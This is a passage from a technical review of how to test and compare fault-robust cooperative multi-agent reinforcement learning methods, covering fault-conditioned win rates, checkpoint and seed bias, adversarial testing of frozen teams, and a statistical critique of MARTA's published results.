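A designer can estimate the value of recognising a faulty teammate before building that ability by training two teams on the same faults. One team receives every agent's true status, and the other has no memory or fault signal. The difference between their returns is roughly the most that recognition could add. In the button task of Zhao and colleagues, the difference would be small because the same fallback works in both cases.

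If the difference is large and the hardware can report faults, an explicit signal is the better choice. A car can compare the acceleration its controller ordered with what its sensors measure and warn the others after one step, whereas inferring the fault from its behaviour might take several. But a hijacked car can send a false report, so teammates should check reports against their own observations where they can. Training should also include late, missing and false signals at realistic rates. Otherwise the team may depend on a signal that works perfectly only in the simulator.

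Memory is worth adding when no reliable fault signal exists, faults last for several steps and the healthy agents can see enough of their teammates' behaviour. The simplest way to add it is a recurrent policy. A separate belief network makes sense if that policy fails to use its memory, because the network can be trained on the true fault status at every step, whereas the team's return gives little information about which agent failed.

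## Testing whether the team has become robust

A team trained with faults may have learned to cope with failures in general, or only with those its simulator produced. Both kinds of team can earn the same return in training, so a designer distinguishes them by freezing the policies and testing them under conditions that differ more and more from training.

| Step | Test | What to report |
|---|---|---|
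| 1 | No faults | Return and win rate, beside those of a team trained without faults |
| 2 | The faults used in training | Win rate in episodes with a fault, and the share of such episodes |
| 3 | Other agents, rates, durations and fault policies | A separate result for each setting, including the worst agent |
| 4 | A new opponent trained against the frozen team | Lowest return found, the opponent's fault budget and its training time |
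| 5 | The fault ends | Return from the disturbed state, and the time until the team performs normally |

Every row also needs the number of training seeds, the number of test episodes, an interval around the result, and the rule used to choose the checkpoint.

### Checkpoints and seeds

A checkpoint is a copy of the policies saved at one point in training. Picking the checkpoint with the best score can inflate every result reported later. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* evaluates teams every 10,000 steps over 32 episodes. Suppose a team's true win rate stays at 80% through 100 evaluations of that size. Its best score will typically be 30 or 31 wins out of 32, so a designer who reports that score overstates the team's win rate by about 15 percentage points.

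The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of episodes and faults, then report results on another. Li and colleagues didn't separate the two. Their "early stopping" keeps the checkpoint with the highest sum of fault-free return, robustness and resilience, the same three measures they report. Early stopping raised these measures by an average of 2.85%, 13.62% and 2.48%, respectively. Some of this gain comes from the selection itself, because the chosen checkpoint can't have a lower sum than the final one. Still, the large gain in robustness suggests that robustness keeps changing after ordinary performance has levelled off, which is a good reason to save checkpoints.

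Results also vary between training runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a method can look strong because of a particular map, number of agents, implementation detail or random seed. Suppose five teams, trained in the same way from different seeds, win 80%, 74%, 71%, 66% and 59% of battles with faults. Their average is 70%, and a 95% interval based on the five results runs from about 60% to 80%. If each team played 1,000 test battles, pooling all 5,000 would give an interval of only ±1.3 points. A designer who wants to know what the training method will produce next time needs the wider interval, because the narrower one describes only these five teams.

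### Win rates in episodes with a fault

An overall win rate mixes episodes that had a fault with episodes that didn't. If each of $T$ steps has a fault with probability $p$, the share of fault-free episodes is $P_0=(1-p)^T$, and the overall win rate is

$$W=P_0W_0+(1-P_0)W_F.$$

Here $W_0$ is the win rate in fault-free episodes, and $W_F$ is the fault-conditioned win rate, the share of wins among episodes with at least one fault.

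With $p=0.02$ and 40 steps, 44.6% of episodes have no fault. A team that wins 80% overall and 95% of its fault-free episodes therefore has

$$W_F=\frac{0.80-0.446\times0.95}{0.554}\approx 68\%.$$

A second team could also win 80% of episodes overall but only 84% of those without faults. It would then win 77% of episodes with a fault, so it would cope with faults much better than the first team despite having the same overall win rate.

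Fault-conditioned rates can mislead when episodes vary in length. At the same per-step fault rate, a battle that ends after 20 steps has a 67% chance of being fault-free, while one that lasts 60 steps has a 30% chance. If quick battles are mostly wins, the fault-free group will have a higher win rate even when faults do no harm.

Paired runs avoid this. The designer draws the fault's time and victim before the episode, then runs the episode twice from the same start and random seed, once with the fault and once without. The two runs are identical until the fault, so the designer can keep every pair that reaches that step and compare how its two runs end. *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) uses a related design to test its measure of how strongly one agent affects another. It applies the same disturbance to the same pair of agents twice within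 an episode, once at a moment that is critical according to the measure and once at a moment that is robust.

The number of faults in an episode also matters, because a team may cope with one fault but lose most episodes with two or more. In the example, 36% of episodes have exactly one fault and 19% have two or more. At high fault rates almost every episode has several faults, which is another reason to measure nominal performance in a separate test.

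### Changing the faults

The third step shows how far the training generalizes to different faults. It's best to change one property at a time: which agent fails, the fault rate, how long each fault lasts, or what the faulty agent does. To test duration alone, for instance, a designer can keep 10% of steps faulty but replace independent one-step faults with 20-step outages.

Averaging over agents can hide a serious weakness. If a team of four wins 85% of battles when any one of the first three agents fails, but only 25% when the fourth fails, the average is still 70%. A team that never trained without its fourth agent could easily produce these results.

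One result per property isn't enough either, because the ranking of two methods may reverse as faults become more frequent. *AgentComm-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for teams with delayed, lost or limited communication, recommends reporting whole robustness curves, normalized performance drops and the stability of rankings. The same reporting would also suit actuator faults.

The usual way of normalizing a drop, dividing it by the nominal return, works badly when that return is close to zero or negative, as it can be in Traffic Junction. Measuring the drop against an untrained team is safer:

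$$\text{drop}=\frac{J_0-J_F}{J_0-J_{\text{untrained}}},$$

where $J_0$ is the return without faults and $J_F$ the return with them. A drop of 1 means that the fault has wiped out everything the team learned.

### A new opponent for the frozen team

An opponent from training is a poor final test, since the team has already adapted to it. The fourth step is to train a new opponent while keeping the team's policies fixed. All teams being compared should face opponents with the same fault budget, information and training time.

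Since this search can also miss the worst attack, the designer should train several opponents from different seeds. A learned opponent that does less damage than random faults has failed to learn, so its result isn't evidence that the team is robust. The designer should then rerun the most damaging opponent on fresh episodes, because picking the worst of several noisy results tends to overstate the damage.

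Letting several agents fail at once makes the search much larger. With ten agents, three of them faulty, and ten actions each, there are 120,000 possible faults at every step. Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, search this space with differential evolution. Their method, RTCA, keeps 400 candidates, each specifying the faulty agents and their actions. To create a new candidate, it adds half the difference between two existing candidates to a third, then mixes the result with an old candidate. It keeps the new candidate or that old one, whichever has the lower estimated team value.

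Zhou and Liu get that estimate by training a new value network on the frozen team. They can't safely use QMIX's own value network, because it estimates values as if every agent will act optimally afterwards. They train the new network with Sarsa, a learning rule that uses the next action actually taken, and add random exploration so that the training data also includes bad actions. Once the network is trained, the tester can change the number of victims without training another attacker.

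RTCA then disturbs the victims' observations to make them choose the selected actions. A test for actuator faults can skip the disturbance and execute those actions directly. The search picks each step's faults without planning ahead, so a learned opponent may find sequences that it misses.

### Robustness and recovery

Li and colleagues define robustness as the average return while a disturbance is present:

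$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{U}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\rho_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big]\Big].$$

Here $u$ is a disturbance drawn from a set $\mathcal{U}$, $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Resilience is the average return after the disturbance has stopped:

$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{U}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s_u\sim\rho_u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=t_u}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-t_u} r_t\,\Big|\,s_{t_u}=s_u\Big]\Big].$$

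The disturbance leaves the team in state $s_u$ at time $t_u$, and $\rho_u$ is the distribution of such states. Read literally, the factor $\gamma^t$ in the published formula would give later recoveries less weight, so the version here counts time from $t_u$.

Both measures average over disturbances, so neither replaces the worst-case test. A team can also score well on one and poorly on the other. In one of the study's examples, two quadrotors recover from a disturbed start and reach their separate goals, but drift around them while noise corrupts their observations. In another, two quadrotors reach a shared goal despite extra and larger obstacles, but fail from a disturbed start close to the goal. One accelerates too hard and overshoots, and neither settles properly afterwards.

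Li and colleagues start each recovery test from a state that the team itself reached under disturbance. A more robust team may reach milder states and so have an easier recovery. Testing every team both from its own disturbed states and from a common set would separate its ability to recover from the severity of its starting states. Agents with memory should also keep it when the fault ends, because resetting it erases their evidence that a teammate recently failed.

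Return alone doesn't show how quickly a team recovers, so the test results should include the number of steps until its reward returns to, say, 90% of the usual level. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), which compares humans with agents based on language models, also measures how groups fail and recover instead of relying on fixed performance scores.

### What carries over from one disturbance to another

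The 2025 study by Li and colleagues is the largest test of these measures covered here. It has 18 tasks in four environments: six with robot hands, six with quadrotors, three in traffic control and three in power-grid voltage control. Twelve of its 13 disturbances alter the observations or actions of one agent or all agents, and these alterations are random, greedy or learned. The last disturbance changes the environment, for example by adding obstacles, and for this one the study counts the worst of 50 trials.

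Each team has one test without disturbance, 13 for robustness and 13 for resilience, which makes 27. With 34 training configurations and five seeds,

$$5\times27\times18\times34=82{,}620.$$

The total is therefore the number of evaluations, and far fewer teams were trained. The work took about 230,000 hours on a consumer graphics processor, so few designers could repeat it.

Robustness to one kind of disturbance poorly predicted robustness to another. Correlations in robustness were significantly lower between disturbances of different types (observations, actions and the environment) than between disturbances of the same type. They were also lower between disturbances of one agent and disturbances of all agents, which the researchers connect to M3DDPG's weakness against a large change in a single agent.

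They call these groups "uncorrelated", but the evidence shows only a lower correlation, which can still be positive. The first comparison appears to use 156 correlations, although 13 disturbances form only 78 pairs, so it probably counts each pair twice, which would make the result look more certain than it is. The 144 correlations in the second comparison would fit a full 12-by-12 table, which includes each disturbance's perfect correlation with itself. The practical advice still holds, because even with a moderate correlation, many teams would have a weakness that a single test misses.

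Fault-free return became less closely linked to robustness and resilience as disturbances did more damage. The strength of this trend was 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience, where 1 is a perfect straight line. This supports improving fault-free return first if a designer expects only mild disturbances.

It is unclear how severe the study's hardest single-agent test was, because the main text gives the weight of 0.2 mentioned earlier, but in the appendix the learned opponent has full control of its victim.

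### Tuning the plain team first

Li and colleagues also varied 15 hyperparameters, the training settings that a designer chooses in advance. In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing these settings had a stronger effect than changing the algorithm.

The settings with the clearest results are parameter sharing, which gives all agents the same network; generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which blends short- and long-range estimates of how good an action was; PopArt, which rescales the critic's targets as returns change; and the ReLU and Leaky ReLU functions inside the network. ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs, while Leaky ReLU lets a small signal through.

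| Setting | Changed alone | Combined with other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Helped | Helped |
| Critic learning rate above the actor's | Helped | Helped |
| Leaky ReLU in place of ReLU | Helped | No added benefit |
| GAE switched off | Helped | No added benefit |
| PopArt switched off | Helped | Helped |
| Parameter sharing switched on | Often hurt | Helped where agents were alike |

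A critic that learns faster can keep up with the changing policies, which makes its estimates more reliable. Leaky ReLU may help because units that stayed at zero in training can switch on unexpectedly when a disturbance changes their inputs. Agents that share parameters have the same weaknesses, and it is harder for them to learn different roles.

These averages don't apply to every task. On the StarCraft map 3m, switching parameter sharing off reduced MAPPO's return from 18.6 to 11.6. On a simulated four-legged robot, switching it off raised the return from 12,256 to 17,261, whereas switching GAE off reduced the return to 8,253. Parameter sharing is therefore probably worth keeping when testing faults in StarCraft. More exploration helped MAPPO and its relative, but its effect on MADDPG depended on the task.

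With the best settings for each task, fault-free return rose by 52.60% on average, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. The researchers then trained ERNIE, the regularisation method in the earlier StarCraft comparison, with the same settings, and its scores on the three measures rose by 89.43%, 65.83% and 82.96% respectively.

The gains are probably somewhat inflated. The researchers picked the best settings using the same measures they report and compared them with one set of defaults for all tasks, which is easier to beat than a well-tuned baseline. But even half the gain would be enough to make a comparison between training methods misleading.

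Designers should therefore tune the plain team before they credit a robust method. Suppose an untuned plain team wins 50% of battles with faults and a tuned robust method wins 65%. If tuning raises the plain team to 62%, the robust method adds only 3 points. Each method should get the same number of tuning trials, the same training time and the same rule for choosing a checkpoint. If a study tunes one method and copies old settings for the rest, as Lee and colleagues did when they chose the number of attacks for WALL, designers should repeat the comparison under equal conditions.

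### Searching for failures without injecting faults

Some teams fail to coordinate from certain starting positions even when every actuator works. These failures are easy to miss in random tests, and testers can later mistake them for damage caused by a fault. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, look for them by comparing the agents' estimates of future reward.

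Their method, DisQ, assumes that each agent has learned its own estimate of the shared return. It adds up the differences between the agents' highest estimates in a starting state $s$:

$$D(s)=\sum_{i<j}\Big|\max_a Q_i(o_i,a)-\max_a Q_j(o_j,a)\Big|,$$

where $o_i$ is what agent $i$ observes. If one agent expects 100 points and another 20, at least one of them is wrong about what the team is going to do. DisQ runs an episode only if $D(s)$ exceeds a threshold, which it sets so that about one starting state in ten passes. Rejecting a state takes one calculation per agent and no simulated play.

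Gross and colleagues tested it in four environments with a budget of 1,000 episodes, repeated 25 times. They counted an episode as a failure if its reward fell to the level of the worst 5% in random testing. In one task, an agent that can't move has to tell another which landmark to visit. The table gives the results for agents that trained separately.

| Search | Episodes run | Failures | Failure rate |
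|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25,000 | 1,250 | 5.0% |
| Genetic | 25,000 | 2,691 | 10.8% |
| Genetic with DisQ | 4,444 | 1,008 | 22.7% |

The genetic search recombines the starting positions that led to low rewards. With DisQ added, the search found fewer failures in total but needed less than a fifth of the episodes, which is useful when simulation is slow.

DisQ improved the search in most configurations, but in one three-agent task it lowered the rate at which random testing found failures from 5.0% to 3.4%. In a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies, it made no useful difference, because 63% to 85% of the failures involved no large disagreement at any point. It also worked poorly on half-trained teams, whose estimates were unreliable. The 25 repetitions mostly reran the search on the same trained policies, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs.

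A low reward doesn't prove that poor coordination caused it. In a two-agent task with separately trained agents, collisions occurred in 48% of the failures and 22% of the other episodes. Collisions were associated with failure, but about half of the failures involved none.

DisQ doesn't transfer directly to several of the algorithms used in fault research. MAPPO has no separate action values for each agent. In VDN, the agents' values add up to the team's value, so values of 8 and 2 may reflect perfect agreement that the team will earn 10. QMIX has a similar problem because it feeds the agents' values into a mixing network, so they needn't match.

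Where the method applies, the states in which it finds failures are useful additions to a fault test. A designer can start paired runs from those states, with and without a fault, to see whether a weak convention also makes failures more damaging. Gross and colleagues didn't inject faults, so this combination is untested. The failure rate from such a search can't be used to estimate the rate in deployment, because the search deliberately picks unusual states. That estimate requires random starting states, drawn in the proportions the team will meet in deployment.

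## What the comparisons show: selective, random and always-on faults

MARTA's own experiments are the most direct evidence on fault schedules. They add MARTA to standard learners on four benchmarks and compare its learned faults with random faults and with two rival methods. MARTA usually did better, and a few of the gains are clearly larger than chance would explain. But hardly any comparisons change only the schedule, so they are better evidence for MARTA as a whole than for selective timing.

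### The main experiments

Mguni and colleagues trained every method with three different random seeds. Every 10,000 training steps, they tested the team on more than 100 episodes with faults. Each comparison pairs a standard learner with the same learner trained under MARTA, using the same networks and hyperparameters.

The table shows the average return over the last five tests of each run, with the standard deviation across the three runs. "One fixed" means the same agent fails in every episode, and "any" means each fault can hit a different agent. The foraging task has a 5×5 grid, four agents and one food item. The last column, Welch's $t$, measures how large the gain is compared with the variation between runs.

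| Task and learner | Agents | Who fails | Fault rate | Standard | With MARTA | Gain | $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction, QMIX | 6 | One fixed | 0.1 | −54.2 ± 1.1 | −48.2 ± 4.7 | 11.1% | 2.2 |
| Traffic Junction, VDN | 4 | Any | 0.1 | −40.1 ± 2.2 | −24.9 ± 0.8 | 37.8% | 11.2 |
| Foraging, QMIX | 4 | Any | 0.2 | 0.65 ± 0.279 | 0.94 ± 0.043 | 44.6% | 1.8 |
| Foraging, VDN | 4 | Any | 0.4 | 0.94 ± 0.002 | 0.97 ± 0.021 | 3.2% | 2.5 |
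| SimpleTag, QMIX | 4 | One fixed | 0.1 | 395.3 ± 14.8 | 479.8 ± 26.2 | 21.4% | 4.9 |
| SimpleTag, MADDPG | 4 | Any | 0.4 | 267.3 ± 9.4 | 297.5 ± 6.5 | 11.2% | 4.6 |

The 2026 version adds StarCraft, where the gains range from 9.3% for QMIX on 8m to 116.7% on 3m.

The percentages are hard to compare across tasks because they depend on the standard learner's return. In foraging, the return normally can't exceed 1, so a VDN team at 0.94 could gain at most 0.06, and MARTA gained half of that. The QMIX team, at 0.65, could gain up to 0.35.

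In the foraging rows, the return also depends heavily on the learner. Standard VDN reached 0.94 with faults on 40% of steps, while QMIX with MARTA reached the same return with faults on 20%. A designer using QMIX could therefore have done at least as well by switching to VDN as by adding MARTA. Li and colleagues similarly found that ordinary tuning can matter more than the choice of algorithm.

### Did the standard teams train with faults?

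In all six comparisons, Mguni and colleagues draw the test faults from the same distribution as the training faults. The standard learners get faults with uniformly random actions, while MARTA gets faults with worst-case actions. The standard learners therefore seem to have trained with random faults, which makes them a tougher baseline than learners trained without faults.

It is less clear which faults the two teams faced in testing. If each faced the kind it had trained on, MARTA's teams had the harder test, and the table understates their advantage. If both faced the same kind, one of them was tested on a kind it had not trained on, which would break the protocol.

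The teams' training differed in more than when faults happen and which agent they affect, because MARTA also changes what the faulty agent does. Its worst-case faults waste far fewer steps than uniformly random ones, half of which change nothing in Traffic Junction. A standard team trained with worst-case actions at random times might have done just as well, and the results in the table don't rule that out.

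The number of faulty steps may also differ. The standard teams train at a set fault rate, while the Switcher controls how often faults occur. Suppose it causes faults on 60% of the steps in a 40-step episode. The team training against it then experiences 24 faulty steps per episode, compared with 4 for a team trained at a rate of 0.1. This extra practice with faults could explain part of the gain, regardless of which states the Switcher chose.

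At the 2025 paper's default switching cost of zero, MARTA approaches always-on training, so a high strike rate is quite possible. Where experiments used that default, the gains in the table can't show that sparse faults work better than constant ones.

### How certain the gains are

With three runs per method, a large percentage gain can easily come from one unusual run. Welch's test compares the gain with the variation between runs:

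$$t=\frac{\bar x_{M}-\bar x_{B}}{\sqrt{(s_M^2+s_B^2)/3}},$$

where $\bar x_M$ and $\bar x_B$ are the average returns with and without MARTA, and $s_M$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations. With so few runs, $t$ has to exceed a value between about 2.9 and 4.3 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The exact threshold is higher when the two spreads are very unequal.

Three of the six gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The clearest by far is the gain in Traffic Junction with VDN, which is 15.2 points with a 95% interval from about 10 to 20. The other two are the SimpleTag gains, whose sizes are uncertain. The 21.4% gain with QMIX could plausibly be anything from 8% to 35%. The remaining three gains could be due to chance, including the 44.6% gain that Mguni and colleagues list first among the headline results in their conference slides.

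Very different sets of runs could produce the average and spread published for standard QMIX on the foraging task. Final returns of 0.33, 0.81 and 0.81 would roughly match both figures, and so would 0.49, 0.49 and 0.97. In the first case, most of MARTA's gain would come from one failed run of standard QMIX. In the second, one standard QMIX run would have beaten MARTA's average.

The evidence for the largest StarCraft gain is even weaker. On 3m, standard training earned 2.57 ± 3.14 and MARTA earned 5.57 ± 1.74, which is the 116.7% improvement. But $t$ is only about 1.4, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 9.

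Returns can't be negative under SMAC's standard scoring, so the three standard runs can have their published average and spread only if at least one of them scored above 6. One standard run must therefore have beaten MARTA's average, while the other two scored below 2. MARTA may have made such failed runs less common, which would be useful, but showing this would take more than three runs.

Both scores are also low. A perfect battle earns about 20 points under standard scoring. In the experiment by Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, on a different map, the attacked team earned 9.4 points while losing every battle. If the 3m experiment used the same scale, the better team probably lost most of its battles too. Because the starting score was so low, doubling it is a much smaller improvement than the percentage suggests.

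Among many comparisons, a few are likely to appear significant by chance. After a standard correction for seven tests (the six in the table and 3m), only Traffic Junction with VDN remains significant.

The consistency of the results counts in MARTA's favour, though. All seven differences have the same sign, which would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening if MARTA had no effect and the comparisons were independent. They aren't fully independent, because they share tasks and software, and MARTA did worse than QMIX in at least one other test, two-agent foraging. Still, MARTA probably helps larger teams on these benchmarks, although the size of the benefit is often unclear.

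### Slower learning in Traffic Junction

The final return doesn't show how long a team took to reach it. Mguni and colleagues also report the area under the learning curve, which adds up the test return over all of training. If two runs are equally long, the one with the larger area had the higher average test return.

In Traffic Junction with QMIX, adding MARTA lowered this area from $-6.08\times10^7$ to $-8.64\times10^7$, a loss of 42.1%. Since MARTA's team finished ahead, it must have been well behind for much of the training. That is a drawback if training time is limited, because a designer who stopped early could have ended up with the worse team. MARTA's three runs varied a lot here as well, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain.

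Learning didn't always slow down. The area improved by 38.8% with VDN in Traffic Junction, by 2.4% with VDN and 23.9% with QMIX in foraging, and by 21.4% with QMIX and 9.9% with MADDPG in SimpleTag. The two Traffic Junction tests differ in learner, team size and fault pattern, so it isn't clear why learning slowed in only one of them.

Recalculating from the printed areas confirms all six of these percentages. Two StarCraft percentages in the 2026 version, for VDN on 3m and QMIX on 2s3z, don't match the areas printed beside them and are best ignored until corrected.

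The StarCraft results are also labelled inconsistently. Mguni and colleagues list SMACv2 among their benchmarks but give the result for "SMAC-3m". The maps 3m, 8m and 2s3z all come from the original SMAC, where every battle on a map starts with the same units in the same places. SMACv2 was designed to vary the units and their starting positions. Mguni and colleagues may have run the old maps in SMACv2's software, but results on those maps don't show that MARTA can handle this variation.

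### Results at higher fault rates

In another Traffic Junction test, Mguni and colleagues varied the fault rate. Standard QMIX's performance fell quickly as faults became more frequent, while QMIX with MARTA showed no drop. This consistency across several fault rates supports the claim that teams trained with MARTA are more robust.

A curve could be flat because the team has learned to respond well to each fault, or because it always drives so cautiously that an extra fault hardly matters. A car that always waits for the junction to clear will do about equally well at every fault rate, but it will be slow when nothing is wrong. Fault-free returns would distinguish the two explanations, but the table of final returns doesn't include them.

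Another test changed which agent failed, or how it behaved, between training and testing. MARTA's performance fell, which Mguni and colleagues take as a sign that generalising to new faults is hard. The test compares MARTA only with itself, so it doesn't show whether a team trained with random faults would have lost more performance or less.

### Learned against random triggers

The most relevant experiment for choosing a schedule is in the 2026 version. It replaces MARTA's learned Switcher with random triggers and leaves the rest in place, so the learner and the fault actions can be the same in both conditions. If the learned Switcher does better, the advantage must come from when faults occur, which agents they affect or how many there are.

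Mguni and colleagues' main lesson is that teams should train "where failure matters most". That lesson depends on the learned Switcher performing best in this comparison. But they publish the result as a plot, without giving the returns and spreads in the text, so the size of any advantage is hard to check. The spread matters a great deal because there are only three seeds.

The random version and the Switcher also need to cause the same number of faults. If the random version causes 4 faulty steps per episode and the Switcher causes 12, the Switcher might do better only because 4 was too few. Raising the random rate to 12 per episode would be a simple check and would need no extra compute.

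The choice of test can favour either team. Test faults at random times favour the randomly trained team, which has practised on exactly that mix, while faults mostly at junctions favour the Switcher's team. A training schedule is clearly better if its team wins both tests. If its team wins only the test that matches its training, the schedule is better only if faults in deployment resemble those in that test.

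Outside MARTA, WALL provides some support for deliberately choosing parts of a fault, though not necessarily all of them. In its coordinated attacks, deliberately choosing the helpers and the starting time made teams more robust, but deliberately choosing the first victim did not.

### MARTA against M3DDPG

M3DDPG represents always-on training in these experiments. In the 2026 version of their paper, Mguni and colleagues report that MARTA-MADDPG did better than M3DDPG in SimpleTag. Both methods build on MADDPG, so the difference shouldn't come from the underlying algorithm.

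Any advantage MARTA has over M3DDPG could still come from several things other than the fault schedule. M3DDPG trains against small shifts in other agents' actions that it never carries out in the simulator, while MARTA's agents experience complete failures and their consequences. Only MARTA's team has therefore practised for a test that disables a pursuer.

Mguni and colleagues argue that constant attacks make teams too cautious. Fault-free episodes could test this explanation. An overly cautious M3DDPG team should do badly even when every agent works, for instance by chasing the evader separately when a joint approach would catch it. A team that had never practised with a failed partner should do well without faults but much worse when one occurs. The remedy would be fewer attacks in the first case and more realistic ones in the second.

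A cleaner baseline for MARTA would be MARTA without the "no fault" option. The Switcher would still pick which agent fails and the Adversary would still pick that agent's action, but some agent would fail at every step. Comparing the two versions would show what the "no fault" option contributes.

### MARTA against EIR-MAPPO

The 2026 version also compares MARTA with EIR-MAPPO, the belief-based method of Li, Guo and colleagues, and the results are closer. The two methods performed about equally well when the fault stayed with one agent, but MARTA did better when it moved between agents.

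EIR-MAPPO assumes one fixed attacker per episode, so when a fault moves between agents, a belief that the same agent is still faulty can mislead the team. The result is a good reason not to use EIR-MAPPO unchanged for such faults. It isn't strong evidence that belief-based methods are worse, since a version trained on faults that start and stop might do much better.

The fixed-agent test may also have missed the case that suits EIR-MAPPO best. In the 2025 definition by Mguni and colleagues, a fixed fault affects the same agent in every episode. The healthy agents can then learn during training which teammate never works, so they have nothing left to infer. Inference is most useful between these two extremes, when one agent, chosen at random each episode, stays faulty until the episode ends. Li, Guo and colleagues designed EIR-MAPPO for this case.

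The two methods may also have used different underlying learning algorithms. EIR-MAPPO uses MAPPO, whereas the published versions of MARTA use QMIX, VDN or MADDPG. Unless both methods ran on the same algorithm, part of the result comes from that difference.

A new comparison should also include BATPAL, a newer method of the same kind as EIR-MAPPO, which updates the team and its adversary at the same time. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026), which introduced BATPAL, reports that it outperforms leading earlier methods under a wide variety of attack strategies.

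### Tuning and checkpoints

The main experiments use identical hyperparameters, which removes one common source of bias but doesn't guarantee equal tuning, because settings that suit MARTA may not suit the standard learner. MARTA also has its own settings, such as how soon a fault ends, and tuning them gives it extra chances to score well.

The amount of tuning is hard to reconstruct. The 2025 paper lists a range of values for several settings, including a weight on an "intrinsic reward" and the output size of an "L function". Neither appears in its description of MARTA, so part of the list may belong to another method.

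In the main text, Mguni and colleagues report results from the checkpoint with the best average return, which tends to overstate the performance of methods whose results fluctuate. The table instead uses the last five checkpoints, whatever their scores, so it better shows what a designer would get by training once and stopping at the planned time.

### A fair test

A fair test would change only the schedule and keep the learner, the fault actions and the amount of practice the same. The table describes six versions for episodes of 40 steps. "Learned" means a trained Switcher makes the choice.

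| Schedule | When faults occur | Who fails | Faulty steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | Learned | Learned | 4 |
| Learned timing | Learned | Random | 4 |
| Learned victim | Random | Learned | 4 |
| Random | Random | Random | 4 |
| Concentrated | Every step in one episode out of ten | Learned | 4 on average |
| Always-on | Every step | Learned | 40 |

Comparing the first four versions separates the benefit of choosing when a fault occurs from the benefit of choosing which agent it affects. If "learned timing" does as well as "selective", for example, a designer can pick the agent at random and avoid the risk that the Switcher keeps choosing the same teammate.

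Always-on training can't be limited to 4 faulty steps in every episode, so the comparison needs two versions of it. The concentrated version has the same total number of faults as the selective schedule but packs them into whole episodes. The full version tests constant attack in its usual form. If only the full version makes the team too cautious, the problem is the amount of disturbance rather than the lack of selection.

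A Switcher with a budget of 4 may not use all of it, so the simplest way to keep the counts equal is to record how many faulty steps it causes in each training episode and give the random schedule the same number in the corresponding episode. If the Switcher causes more faults late in training, the random schedule will too.

Every schedule should use the same fault policy, first with uniformly random actions and then with worst-case ones. This would show whether MARTA's advantage in the main table came from its schedule or from its more harmful faults. All methods should also get the same number of simulated steps, including any steps used only to train an opponent.

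For tuning, each method could get 20 combinations of settings, chosen on one set of seeds and faults. The designer would then retrain the best combination on new seeds, take the final checkpoint and test it on faults that no method has trained on. A useful test set would contain:

- actuators that stick at their last action for 20 steps
- one agent that fails halfway through the episode and never recovers
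- single-step faults at random times
- single-step faults in the states where forced failures do the most damage
- a new opponent trained against each frozen team
- episodes without faults

Each test needs its own result. Tests with random single faults measure how much performance a team would lose on average if breakdowns happened by chance, while tests with faults in damaging states or with the new opponent measure how badly the team can do. Selective training might do better on the second kind of test and worse on the first, which an overall average would hide.

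Three seeds are too few for this comparison. If the difference and spread on 3m are typical, a test would need about twelve runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size. Running six schedules with each of two fault policies on twelve seeds would take 144 training runs per task, not counting tuning.

The experiments in the 2025 paper took a lot of computing, 80,900 processor-core hours, not counting the search for good settings. Traffic Junction would be a sensible first task because MARTA made its clearest gain there and a designer can see where on the grid the faults occur. Foraging would be a good next task because a failure there often removes strength that the team can't replace.

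Ideally, a group that developed none of the methods would run the test, because all the MARTA results above come from its developers. The ICML version by Mguni and colleagues has passed peer review, but reviewers don't normally repeat a paper's experiments, and results can differ between groups. On one StarCraft map, standard QMIX's win rate against ROMANCE's attackers was twice as high in Lee and colleagues' tests as in the original ones. That difference is larger than most of the gains these papers report.
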